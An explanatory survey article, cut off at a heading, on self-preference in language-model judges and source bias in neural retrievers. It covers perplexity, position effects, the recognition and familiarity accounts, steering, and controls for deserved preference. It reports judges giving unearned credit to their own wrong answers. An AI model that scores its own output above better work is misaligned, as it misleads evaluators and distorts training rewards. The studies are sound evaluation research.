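# Self-preference and source bias: how AI judges and search models favour AI-written text, and the feedback loops that may follow

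## How language models judge, rank and learn from text

Self-preference is a language model's tendency, when judging text, to rate its own output above other output of equal quality. Source bias is a similar tendency in search systems, which may rank AI-written documents above human-written ones with the same meaning and relevance. Both became research topics in 2023 and 2024, when developers had begun using chatbots to grade other chatbots and AI-written pages were spreading across the web.

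A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text. This ability also lets it write text and, with a suitable instruction, assess it. One model may therefore draft a job application that another model, or the same one, then scores. If such scores favour machine-written prose, people who write their own text are at a disadvantage when they compete with it. The bias could also spread, because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote or selected.

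### Prediction and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), an example model given the opening "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other words less. To write, the program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Training adjusts the model so that it assigns higher probability to the tokens that actually came next in a very large collection of text.

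Language models judge text using the same next-word probabilities they use to write it. To check whether a sentence is favourable, one can give the model the prompt "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. A model compares two essays in the same way, even if it first writes out some reasoning. No separate component measures quality, so anything that shifts the probabilities can shift the verdict, including how familiar the text is to the model.

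Perplexity puts a number on that familiarity. It measures how surprising a text is to a given model, and it equals the exponential of minus the mean log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n )

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to a token, given the tokens before it. Suppose every token gets a probability of 0.5. The natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69, so the mean is also −0.69, and the perplexity is exp(0.69), or 2. If every token gets 0.25, the mean is −1.39 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Unlikely tokens raise perplexity sharply, so a sentence with half its tokens at 0.5 and half at 0.125 also has a perplexity of 4, although its average probability is above 0.3.

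Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that scores it. Jurafsky and Martin add that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. Low perplexity also doesn't indicate quality, since clichés score low and fluent falsehoods can too.

A model writes by drawing tokens that it rates as probable, so its own prose tends to have low perplexity for it. Prose from related models also tends to have lower perplexity, as Awuni, Achenie and colleagues found in *Who Judges Matters* (2026). They had four families of openly downloadable models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) each judge answers from all four. The mean log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, the two values in the worked example. AI-written text also seems to be more predictable in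 general. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared human passages with AI versions of the same content, and the AI versions had lower perplexity when measured with either a Llama or a Qwen model.

### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model asked to score a text or to choose the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then names a winner or a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and returns a number. Comparing pairs reveals small differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 models to 4,950 for 100. Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but it separates similar answers less well, and its scores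 shift when the judge is replaced. The prompt can also include a reference solution. On a small set of maths problems, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

Language models are attractive as judges because human raters are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

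Judges also react to things that should not matter, most famously the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues produced pairs of very similar answers by having one model answer each question twice, then showed each pair to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent result in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and an early Claude model in 24%. Their remedy, which is still standard, is to ask twice with the answers swapped and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Evaluators with many comparisons can instead randomise the order and let the effect average out.

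Evidence on how much of this problem remains is mixed. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five language models from 2026 and found that swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same comparison did. For two judges from the 2024 generation, the figures were 37 and 21. These results suggest that position effects have almost disappeared. But in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges choose between news summaries of nearly equal length and content, and swapping the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of forced choices, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. Allowing the answer "Equal" and adding a step of reflection on each criterion together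 cut the disagreement between orders by 44–65%.

Zarei and colleagues used older models as judges, which may explain part of the gap. The texts being compared probably explain the rest. When two texts are hard to tell apart, the judge has little else to go on, so their order has more influence on its choice. This matters for research on self-preference because careful experiments use closely matched texts, where the influence of order is greatest.

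In the panel of Awuni and colleagues, swapping the order changed the winner in 55% of pairs. Counting those pairs as ties removes the position effect but also discards any real preference the judge had in them, so the measured bias may be too small. Scoring texts one at a time doesn't avoid position effects either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that when judges grade by a rubric, the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores shifts the result.

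Language models are used as judges in three ways. They score answers on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They supply rewards during training, a use that Ye, Wang and colleagues noted in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024). They can also screen submissions by scoring job applications for an employer, essays for a school or manuscripts for a journal. A biased verdict has quite different consequences in each of these uses, even if the prompt is nearly the same.

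### How search systems rank documents

Search systems have to score far more documents than a judge could read, so they work in stages. The retriever scores documents for relevance to a query. Older retrievers match words. In BM25, the most common method of this type, each query word that occurs in a document adds to the document's score. A word adds more if it is rare in the whole collection and if it occurs often in the document, with diminishing returns for repetition and a correction for document length. In Jurafsky and Martin's example from Shakespeare's 37 plays, "Romeo" occurs in one play and has a rarity weight of 1.57, while "good" occurs in all of them and has a weight of 0.

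Word matching fails when the searcher and the writer use different words for the same thing. Neural retrievers avoid this problem by using embeddings, lists of numbers that a trained network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One network embeds the query and another embeds each document. To score a document's relevance, the system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. For a query with the embedding (1, 2), a document at (3, 1) scores 5 and a document at (0, 1) scores 2. Since the document embeddings do not depend on the query, the system computes them once and stores them.

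A re-ranker is slower and more accurate. It processes the query and the document together, so it can account for how words in one relate to words in the other. Running it on an entire collection for every query would take too much computation, so a typical system uses a faster method such as BM25 to pick the top candidates and re-ranks only those. In many products, a language model then writes an answer from the best results, which is called retrieval-augmented generation.

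Neural retrievers and re-rankers are usually language models that developers have trained further on queries with examples of relevant and irrelevant passages. This training includes no definition of relevance, so the model learns whatever features separate the two groups. Huang and colleagues argue that these include surface features such as fluency.

### How model output returns to training

Language models learn mainly from text scraped from the web, much of it from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes regular snapshots of billions of pages. AI-written text that people post online can therefore enter the training data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for the detector's errors. Developers filter crawled text heavily before training, but some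 AI text still gets through. In two widely used training collections, FineWeb and Nemotron, the estimated probability of AI-generated text is flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and rises sharply afterwards, according to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026). The fear is that this will lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over generations of models trained on earlier models' output.

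The other route does not involve the web. A developer has a model write several answers to a prompt, a judge ranks them, and training makes answers like the top-ranked one more probable. Anthropic does something similar with its "constitution", a document that sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have. Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) that the company uses the document in training to create synthetic data (data that a model produces) and to rank responses.

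A bias too weak to change a judge's verdict can still affect training. Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models, which are judges that are cheap to run and return a probability for each option without writing any text. Four irrelevant cues, such as the order of the answers or an emotional tone, moved the typical model's probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of prompts without changing the winner. That shift would not show on a leaderboard, but it would affect training if a developer used the probability as a reward.

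### Telling bias from quality

Researchers define self-preference in different ways. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) describes it as models' tendency to favour their own responses when judging. The stricter definition also requires the responses to be of equal quality, and this requirement causes most of the difficulty. Family preference is a judge's tendency to favour output from other models by the same developer or in the same series.

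A raw win rate, the share of comparisons that a model's answers win, does not show whether a judge is biased towards its own answers, because a model that writes better answers should prefer its own. Suppose people choose model A's answers over model B's 70% of the time. If A is the judge and also picks its own answers 70% of the time, its win rate is high but gives no sign of bias. If B is the judge and picks its own answers 45% of the time, it favours itself by 15 points, even though it still picks A's answers more often.

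In an early study, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and an early Claude model gave itself one 25% higher. But both models also favoured some others, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and there was little data, so the researchers could not tell whether self-preference existed. They noted that a controlled test was hard to build because rewriting an answer in another model's style tends to change its quality as well.

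Awuni and colleagues show that comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families can be a badly misleading measure of self-preference. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (+16 points) and Yi not at all (−0.4), but the scores mostly reflected which family wrote better answers (correlation 0.95). They then held the answers fixed and varied the judge. Yi's answers received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three, while Qwen's received 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 points, and Yi had looked neutral only because its answers were weak. Across the four families, this bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

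Perplexity may account for much of this preference. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for how predictable each answer was to the judge, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%, though they present this as a description and not as proof of cause. Self-preference also varies by model. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates that it is positive for GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost zero for two weaker Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B.

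Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "source bias" in search, and a way to test for it, in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had language models rewrite human documents and gave each rewrite the relevance label of its original. The two versions have the same content but different authorship. Their quality may also differ, since a rewrite can be clearer than its source, and a retriever that favours clearer text may be working as intended.

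All these designs need a reference verdict, an independent decision about which text is better. Maths and code problems have known answers, but essays rarely do. An uninvolved model could provide the verdict, but it may share the judge's tastes. Human raters also disagree. The two whose labels Awuni and colleagues used gave the same verdict on only two thirds of 400 pairs. On the pairs where they agreed, taking their verdict into account did not reduce the family effect, which is fairly good evidence that differences in quality did not cause it.

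How much any one case matters depends on the size of the effect, whether the favoured text is better, and whether the effect feeds back into training. A few points can change a ranking when competitors are close. The average lift of 6.7 points in the panel of Awuni and colleagues exceeds eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a well-known leaderboard. If the favoured text is better, the judge may simply be right, and a correction would penalise good writing. A biased judge that supplies training rewards directly affects the next model. If its scores are used only for a leaderboard, they mislead readers, and the damage may end there unless developers choose their training methods by that leaderboard.

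## GPT-4 and Llama 2 judging their own news summaries

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology to describe an AI judge's preference for its own answers, but they had too little data to determine whether it existed. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for analysing evaluations, re-examined the votes on the Zheng group's 80-question benchmark. GPT-4 agreed closely with the 58 human experts but seemed to prefer its own answers slightly. Neither analysis explained what might cause this preference.

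Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that AI judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which developers have long since replaced, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. But much of the later work on the causes of self-preference starts from their experiment.

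### The summary experiment

The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which come with human-written summaries. A summary is one sentence in XSUM and a few short highlights in CNN/DailyMail. Each of the three models summarised the articles in the same formats, and the researchers standardised punctuation and capitalisation so that these wouldn't reveal which summaries people had written.

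They then asked each model which summaries were better, to measure self-preference, and which ones it had written, to measure self-recognition. A model has no memory of summaries it wrote in a separate conversation. It has to rely on statistical regularities in the text, as *AwarenessBench* (2026) notes of a similar test.

In the pairwise test, the model compared its own summary with one by another model or a human, without being told who wrote either. The researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to the two answers and averaged them over both orders of the summaries. The averaging mattered because swapping the order reversed 25% of GPT-4's preferences, 58% of GPT-3.5's and 89% of Llama 2's. In the individual test, the model read one summary at a time, answered yes or no when asked if it had written it, and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers turned these ratings into shares of their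 total, so a 3 for the model's own summary and a 2 for another gives a self-preference score of 0.6.

GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time in the pairwise test, where guessing would give 50%. The other two models also beat 50% overall, but Llama 2 could tell its own summaries from human ones but not from the GPT models'. Human summaries were the easiest for all three to rule out, so some of this "self-recognition" may be an ability to tell machine text from human text.

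Recognition was much weaker in the individual test. Llama 2 gave a probability of about 72% that it was the author, whoever had written the summary. GPT-4's average probability was below 20% for every source, including GPT-4 itself.

All three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was human-written. To see whether quality could justify the preferences between models, Panickssery and colleagues hired 20 annotators, who made 900 comparisons. The annotators chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, and they chose GPT-3.5's over Llama 2's 58% of the time. The annotators' preferences were clearly weaker than the models' self-preference, especially GPT-4's. But these percentages are averages, so they don't show whether GPT-4 chose its own summary in the cases where it was worse.

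### The case that recognition causes the preference

The causal claim rests mainly on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow task. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles from one collection, and both models then exceeded 90% accuracy. Across all versions of the models, self-preference scores rose roughly linearly with recognition scores. The pattern held when the training articles came from one collection and the test articles from the other. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's confidence that an individual XSUM summary was its own had a rank correlation of 0.41 with its preference for that summary.

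Fine-tuning of any kind might have moved both scores. To check this, the researchers trained other versions to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. The scores of these versions fell on the same line. That suggests the link isn't limited to recognition training, though a hidden factor that drives both scores would produce the same line.

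The causation could also run the other way, with models identifying summaries as their own because those summaries are better. To test this, the researchers had judges compare summaries from the fine-tuned and original models. The average preference for the fine-tuned models' summaries was 0.46, slightly below an even 0.5, so the training had not improved the writing.

The researchers also told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes with the labels swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the label was false. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for them on CNN/DailyMail, and none for Llama 2 on either collection. So information about authorship can change a judge's choice, at least for some models and texts. This doesn't show that judges infer authorship and act on it without labels.

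Another possible, more mundane explanation is that a model that has learned to choose a certain kind of text when asked "which did you write?" keeps choosing it when asked "which is better?". Both pairwise questions offer the same two summaries, and fine-tuning made the models more confident in their answers to both. Panickssery and colleagues called their evidence initial and suggested a stronger test, altering a text so that the judge no longer recognises it and seeing whether the preference disappears.

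### Familiarity as a rival explanation

A judge might favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) argued in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges overrate text with low perplexity (text that is more predictable to the model), whoever wrote it. A model's own text has low perplexity for that model, so the result looks like self-preference.

They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Eight of the models in this dataset served as judges. The bias score compares how often a judge agrees with people in two situations:

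bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer that answer) − P(judge picks the other answer | people prefer the other answer)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases (94.5%) where they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 (42.5%) where they preferred the other answer. The difference, 0.52, is the highest score among the eight models. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also had clearly positive scores, and three weak models had slightly negative ones.

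The figure of 0.52 probably overstates GPT-4's bias. People preferred its answers in 88% of these comparisons, and when one side is that much better, the few votes against it are likely to include many mistakes and close calls. Even a fair judge would disagree with many of those votes. The researchers' example is a close call. A user asked for a list of blue items, and GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the objects around the user. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own.

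To test the role of perplexity, Wataoka and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Most of the six judges they could test favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges made similar choices in both groups, so authorship seemed to have little additional effect.

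The researchers left GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, out of this analysis because they couldn't obtain its perplexities. They found that newer Llama models also reacted more strongly to perplexity than people did. But the dataset had no human votes on those models' own answers, so the researchers couldn't test whether authorship made a further difference.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart on ordinary data, because a model's own text tends to be both recognisable and predictable. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should favour another model's text just as much when it is equally predictable, and it could favour its own text even while failing every test of recognition. If recognition is the cause, the bias should be concentrated in texts the judge identifies as its own, and it should persist when predictability is held equal. Labels should also affect the bias. The label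 swap on XSUM fits recognition better, because a label hardly changes how predictable a summary is.

Later measurements suggest that familiarity explains much of the preference but not all of it. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for predictability, more than a third of the family effect remained. *Fairness or Fluency* (2026) found that one judge's preferences between answers in different languages had a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity. That study concerned bias between languages, so it is only indirect evidence about self-preference.

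Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested both accounts on the same data. Their judges checked outputs against specific requirements, and on two of the three benchmarks a program could determine the right verdict. The researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate for unrelated models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They ran the tests of the two accounts on nine open models:

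| Benchmark | Lowest-perplexity quarter of outputs | Judge identified the output as its own | Judge did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Following instructions | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Medical advice | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |

On code, the judges still favoured themselves when all the outputs were highly predictable, which familiarity alone wouldn't produce. The bias was also confined to code that they identified as their own. The other two benchmarks provide much less evidence, partly because these judges showed little bias on them. The estimates for less predictable outputs were too uncertain to be useful. The result on code also has another possible explanation. A judge may identify a program as its own because it mistakes the program for a correct one, and the same error would then lead it to pass the program.

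### Disguising the author

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, ran the kind of test that Panickssery and colleagues had suggested. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages, with known answers. Each model chose an option, gave a short reason, and then judged its own response against another model's. They focused on "harmful" cases, in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

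The stronger judges overrated themselves. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a 73% win rate against the other models, when the true figure was 66%. Self-recognition and self-preference were also correlated, at 0.63 across more than 6,000 harmful cases.

For the first disguise, an uninvolved model replaced only two words in the judge's own response with synonyms. Judges then recognised their own responses less often and chose the correct competitor more often. Among four additional judges, accuracy in the harmful cases rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, with Kimi K2, for example, going from 28.8% to 32.2%. Damage to the text is unlikely to explain this, since human raters saw no difference in quality across 2,500 judgements, and judges reacted much less when the edited response came from another model.

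Mahbub and Feng credit the improvement to weaker recognition, but a preference for familiar text would also explain it. A synonym that the model would not have chosen makes the text less predictable to that model, an effect that some detectors of AI-written text rely on. Recognition also changed very little in some tests. Kimi K2's accuracy at identifying its own responses fell only from 67.0% to 65.9%. In a separate test on code, the researchers restyled programs without changing their behaviour. When Llama 3.3 70B judged its own faulty programs against correct ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, while its recognition stayed at about 14%. The code samples appear to be small, but weaker recognition can't easily explain this gain.

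In the second, more extensive disguise, the judge paraphrased the competitor's response so that both responses were in the judge's own style. Under both accounts, this should have reduced self-preference, because the stylistic clues were gone and the competitor's text should have become more familiar to the judge. Instead, judges identified their own responses more often and favoured their own wrong answers more strongly.

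According to the researchers, once style no longer separates the responses, the judge picks the one it agrees with. This makes sense, because the misreading that led a model to the wrong option is likely to do so again when it judges. Style still had some influence, though. When the researchers attached the judge's own reasoning to the competitor's correct option, the three stronger judges became more likely to choose that option.

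Agreement is therefore a third cause, and disguising an answer can't remove it without changing what the answer claims. Agreement is also harder to call a bias, because a judge has to rely on its own view of what is correct. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the realistic aim is to stop the judge from relying on that view too heavily.

### Steering the judge

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, changed the judge model, rather than the text, using a method called steering. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Steering adds a fixed list, called a steering vector, to these activations while the model runs. The researchers built one vector by subtracting the average activations for biased verdicts from the average for unbiased ones. They optimised another to make the desired verdict more likely and the biased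 one less likely.

Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own XSUM summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three uninvolved models set the reference verdicts by majority vote. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed when the judge did not know who had written the summaries, and the share that changed when the researchers used a version of the judge trained on examples of good verdicts. An ideal correction would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the others.

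| Method | Wrongly chose its own | Rightly chose its own | Rightly chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Further training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The averaged vector reversed nearly all of the biased verdicts, but it also reversed most of the verdicts where the judge was right to prefer its own summary. It seems to push the judge away from its own summary whether or not that summary is better. Further training corrected only half as many biased verdicts but reversed far fewer correct ones. A prompt warning the judge about self-preference corrected no biased verdicts.

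The experiment shows that a simple change to the activations can control whether this model chooses its own summary, but not whether that change acts on recognition, familiarity or agreement. A vector for recognition itself would be more informative. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work in which Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery extracted such a vector from the chat version of Llama 3 8B and used it to make the model claim or deny having written a text. Applying it to a judge and measuring the change in self-preference would test fairly directly whether recognition causes self-preference.

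### Whether newer models recognise their own text

Researchers have also found self-preference in newer models than those they first tested. Pombal and colleagues found it on code in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that recent judges of combined text and images tend to score their own outputs higher. The evidence on self-recognition is much less consistent.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself*, tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read every text and answered whether it was the author. A model that always answered "no" would have been right 90% of the time, since other models wrote nine texts in ten. The models averaged only 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. When they had to name the author from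 a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as random guessing. At least 94% of their answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts.

Some of these failures had causes other than an inability to tell texts apart. In its written reasoning, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" in one case because it seemed unwise to claim authorship without certainty. In another, it reasoned that it couldn't be the author because GPT-5 had not been released yet. The models also associated good writing with GPT and Claude in their reasoning. The format was difficult too, because the models judged one text at a time, as in the individual test where GPT-4 had also been reluctant to claim authorship.

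Earlier studies also disagree about whether models can recognise their own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition, because models chose the answer that seemed best. It says Laine and colleagues found mixed results, with some models clearly above chance. Davidson's finding weakens the case that recognition causes self-preference, since it suggests that a model can claim a text as its own because it prefers it.

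A judge may also react to its own text without being able to identify it when asked. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models read answers from all five and measured how uncertain each model was about the next word. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own text. In further tests, the effect was essentially absent in the smallest models and grew with size. It was also absent in models trained only to predict text, and appeared after developers trained them to act as assistants.

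The researchers traced part of the effect to an internal signal that tracks how surprising each word is to the model. If this signal also influences verdicts, then recognition and familiarity are partly the same thing, because the model recognises its own text by its low surprise. When asked, models could also report whether someone else had written part of their reply, but they used a different mechanism. This separate mechanism would explain how a model can fail the tests of Bai and colleagues and still favour its own answers. However, G. and Lindsey measured uncertainty, not verdicts, so it is still an inference that low surprise leads to a better score.

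## Testing whether the judge's own answer is really better

Recognition, familiarity and agreement could each explain why a judge prefers its own answer, but the answer may also be better. Researchers can check this using tasks with known answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions, and a set of short programming exercises that a computer can test.

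### How much self-preference is deserved

The judges were eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

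Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks, and they chose their own answers more often. Chen and colleagues tested whether those choices were right by looking at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. In these pairs, when Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, two of the strongest judges, chose their own answer, it was correct at least 95% of the time in maths and 81% to 89% of the time on the other tasks.

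Most of their self-preference was therefore deserved, but this doesn't mean they judged fairly. A model that solves nearly every problem would do well on this measure even if it always chose itself. A more informative measure is how often a judge chooses its own answer when that answer is wrong and its opponent's is right. Qwen2.5 72B did so 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on factual questions, compared with 55% and 52% over all pairs. Stronger models generally gave fewer wrong answers, but they were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

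The 86% figure is based on very few mistakes, and it is an average that weights every opponent equally. Qwen chose its own answer every time against five of the seven opponents, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral Small. On factual questions, the rate ranged from 100% against the smallest Llama model to 21% against GPT-4o. If the judge were only reacting to its own text, the opponent shouldn't matter this much. One possible reason is that a very small model may pick the right option but explain it badly, and a judge that can't determine the answer may go by the explanation.

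Judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. With reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B chose its own wrong maths answers 19% of the time instead of 57%. The effect was smaller on factual questions, where the rate for Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 73% to 69%. Versions of these models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length mostly did better still. On code, DeepSeek's version of Llama 70B chose its own faulty programs 9% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model when it reasoned first. But some of this improvement may be because each version judged its own answers and so faced a different set of mistakes.

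### A control for questions the judge can't answer

A judge that got a question wrong often can't tell which answer is right. It may then choose a wrong answer no matter who wrote it, and if that answer is its own, the error looks like self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*

They first split the bias into two parts. Unearned credit is the average probability that the judge gives its own answer when that answer is worse. Unrecognised merit is the average probability that it gives the opponent's answer when its own is better. Accuracy here means the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer really is better.

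bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit − accuracy × unrecognised merit

Suppose a judge's answers are better in 70% of pairs. It chooses its own answer 50% of the time when that answer is worse and 90% of the time when it is better, so it wrongly rejects its better answers 10% of the time. The bias is the share of all pairs in which it wrongly chooses its own answer minus the share in which it wrongly rejects it, or 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.08. This equals the difference between how often the judge chooses its own answer (78% of pairs) and how often that answer is better (70%).

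But a positive result can occur without self-preference. A judge that chooses by coin toss has rates of 50% for both unearned credit and unrecognised merit. If its answers are better in 30% of pairs and worse in the other 70%, its measured bias is (0.7 × 0.5) − (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.20, even though authorship has no influence on its choices.

To isolate unearned credit, the researchers therefore take a question on which the judge's answer lost to an opponent's, according to the reference verdict. They then find another model whose answer also lost to that opponent's. The judge compares this substitute answer with the opponent's, just as it did with its own. The researchers subtract the probability the judge gives the substitute from the probability it gives its own answer. If the judge gives its own answer 60% and the substitute 55%, only the 5-point excess counts as self-preference. When several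 substitutes are available, the researchers average over them.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experiments. These were the tasks of Chen and colleagues, the open-ended tasks of *Beyond the Surface*, the news summaries of Panickssery and colleagues, and the reading questions of Mahbub and Feng. Over 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. In 44% of the experiments, the excess was zero or negative. The table shows some of the results:

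| Judge | Task | Support for its own worse answer | Excess over the control (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 | 104 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading questions | 33.5% | −7.6 | 2,341 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading questions | 35.3% | 6.5 | 2,146 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 | 324 |
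| Qwen2.5 3B | Factual questions | 53.9% | 2.8 | 173 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths | 54.1% | 20.0 | 20 |

GPT-4 gave more support to other models' losing summaries than to its own. This is only weak evidence that it was biased against itself, because the substitutes came from newer models (Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B) and may have been better than GPT-4's summaries. The control only requires that both summaries lost to the same opponent. But the result does show that GPT-4's support for its own weaker summaries may have had nothing to do with who wrote them.

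The stronger Qwen models still showed self-preference after the control. On factual questions, the excess rose with model size, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 for the largest. So in this family, stronger models are still more biased when they are wrong, although the bias in the largest model is less than a third of the original figure. The control also changed which judges looked worst. On code, Qwen2.5 72B had one of the lowest rates of unearned credit among eleven judges, but the largest excess.

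To separate self-preference from agreement, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The two responses then differed only in wording and reasoning, so agreement with the conclusion can't explain any remaining excess. Averaged over maths, factual questions and code, the excess was 7.9 points for Qwen2.5 72B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5 32B and 13.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. The other eight judges showed no excess.

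The benefit of reasoning became less clear. With reasoning, the excess was lower for all five judges on factual questions and for four of the five on code, but higher for three on maths, where Qwen2.5 14B's rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points. The runs with reasoning included many more cases, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and Roytburg and colleagues call the evidence inconsistent. Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before judging whether answers followed instructions. More reasoning made the verdicts slightly more accurate but didn't reduce self-preference.

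The control has several limits. For the open-ended tasks, the reference verdicts came from other language models, which may themselves be biased, and Roytburg and colleagues recommend using human verdicts instead. Substitutes can also lose for different reasons or by different margins than the answers they replace. When the researchers used only substitutes from models of similar ability, they found similar results, but the estimates were less precise. They also caution that the remaining 10.4% could come from another feature of the experiments. Because strong judges make few mistakes, there is least evidence about the judges that seem most biased.

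### Preference for related models

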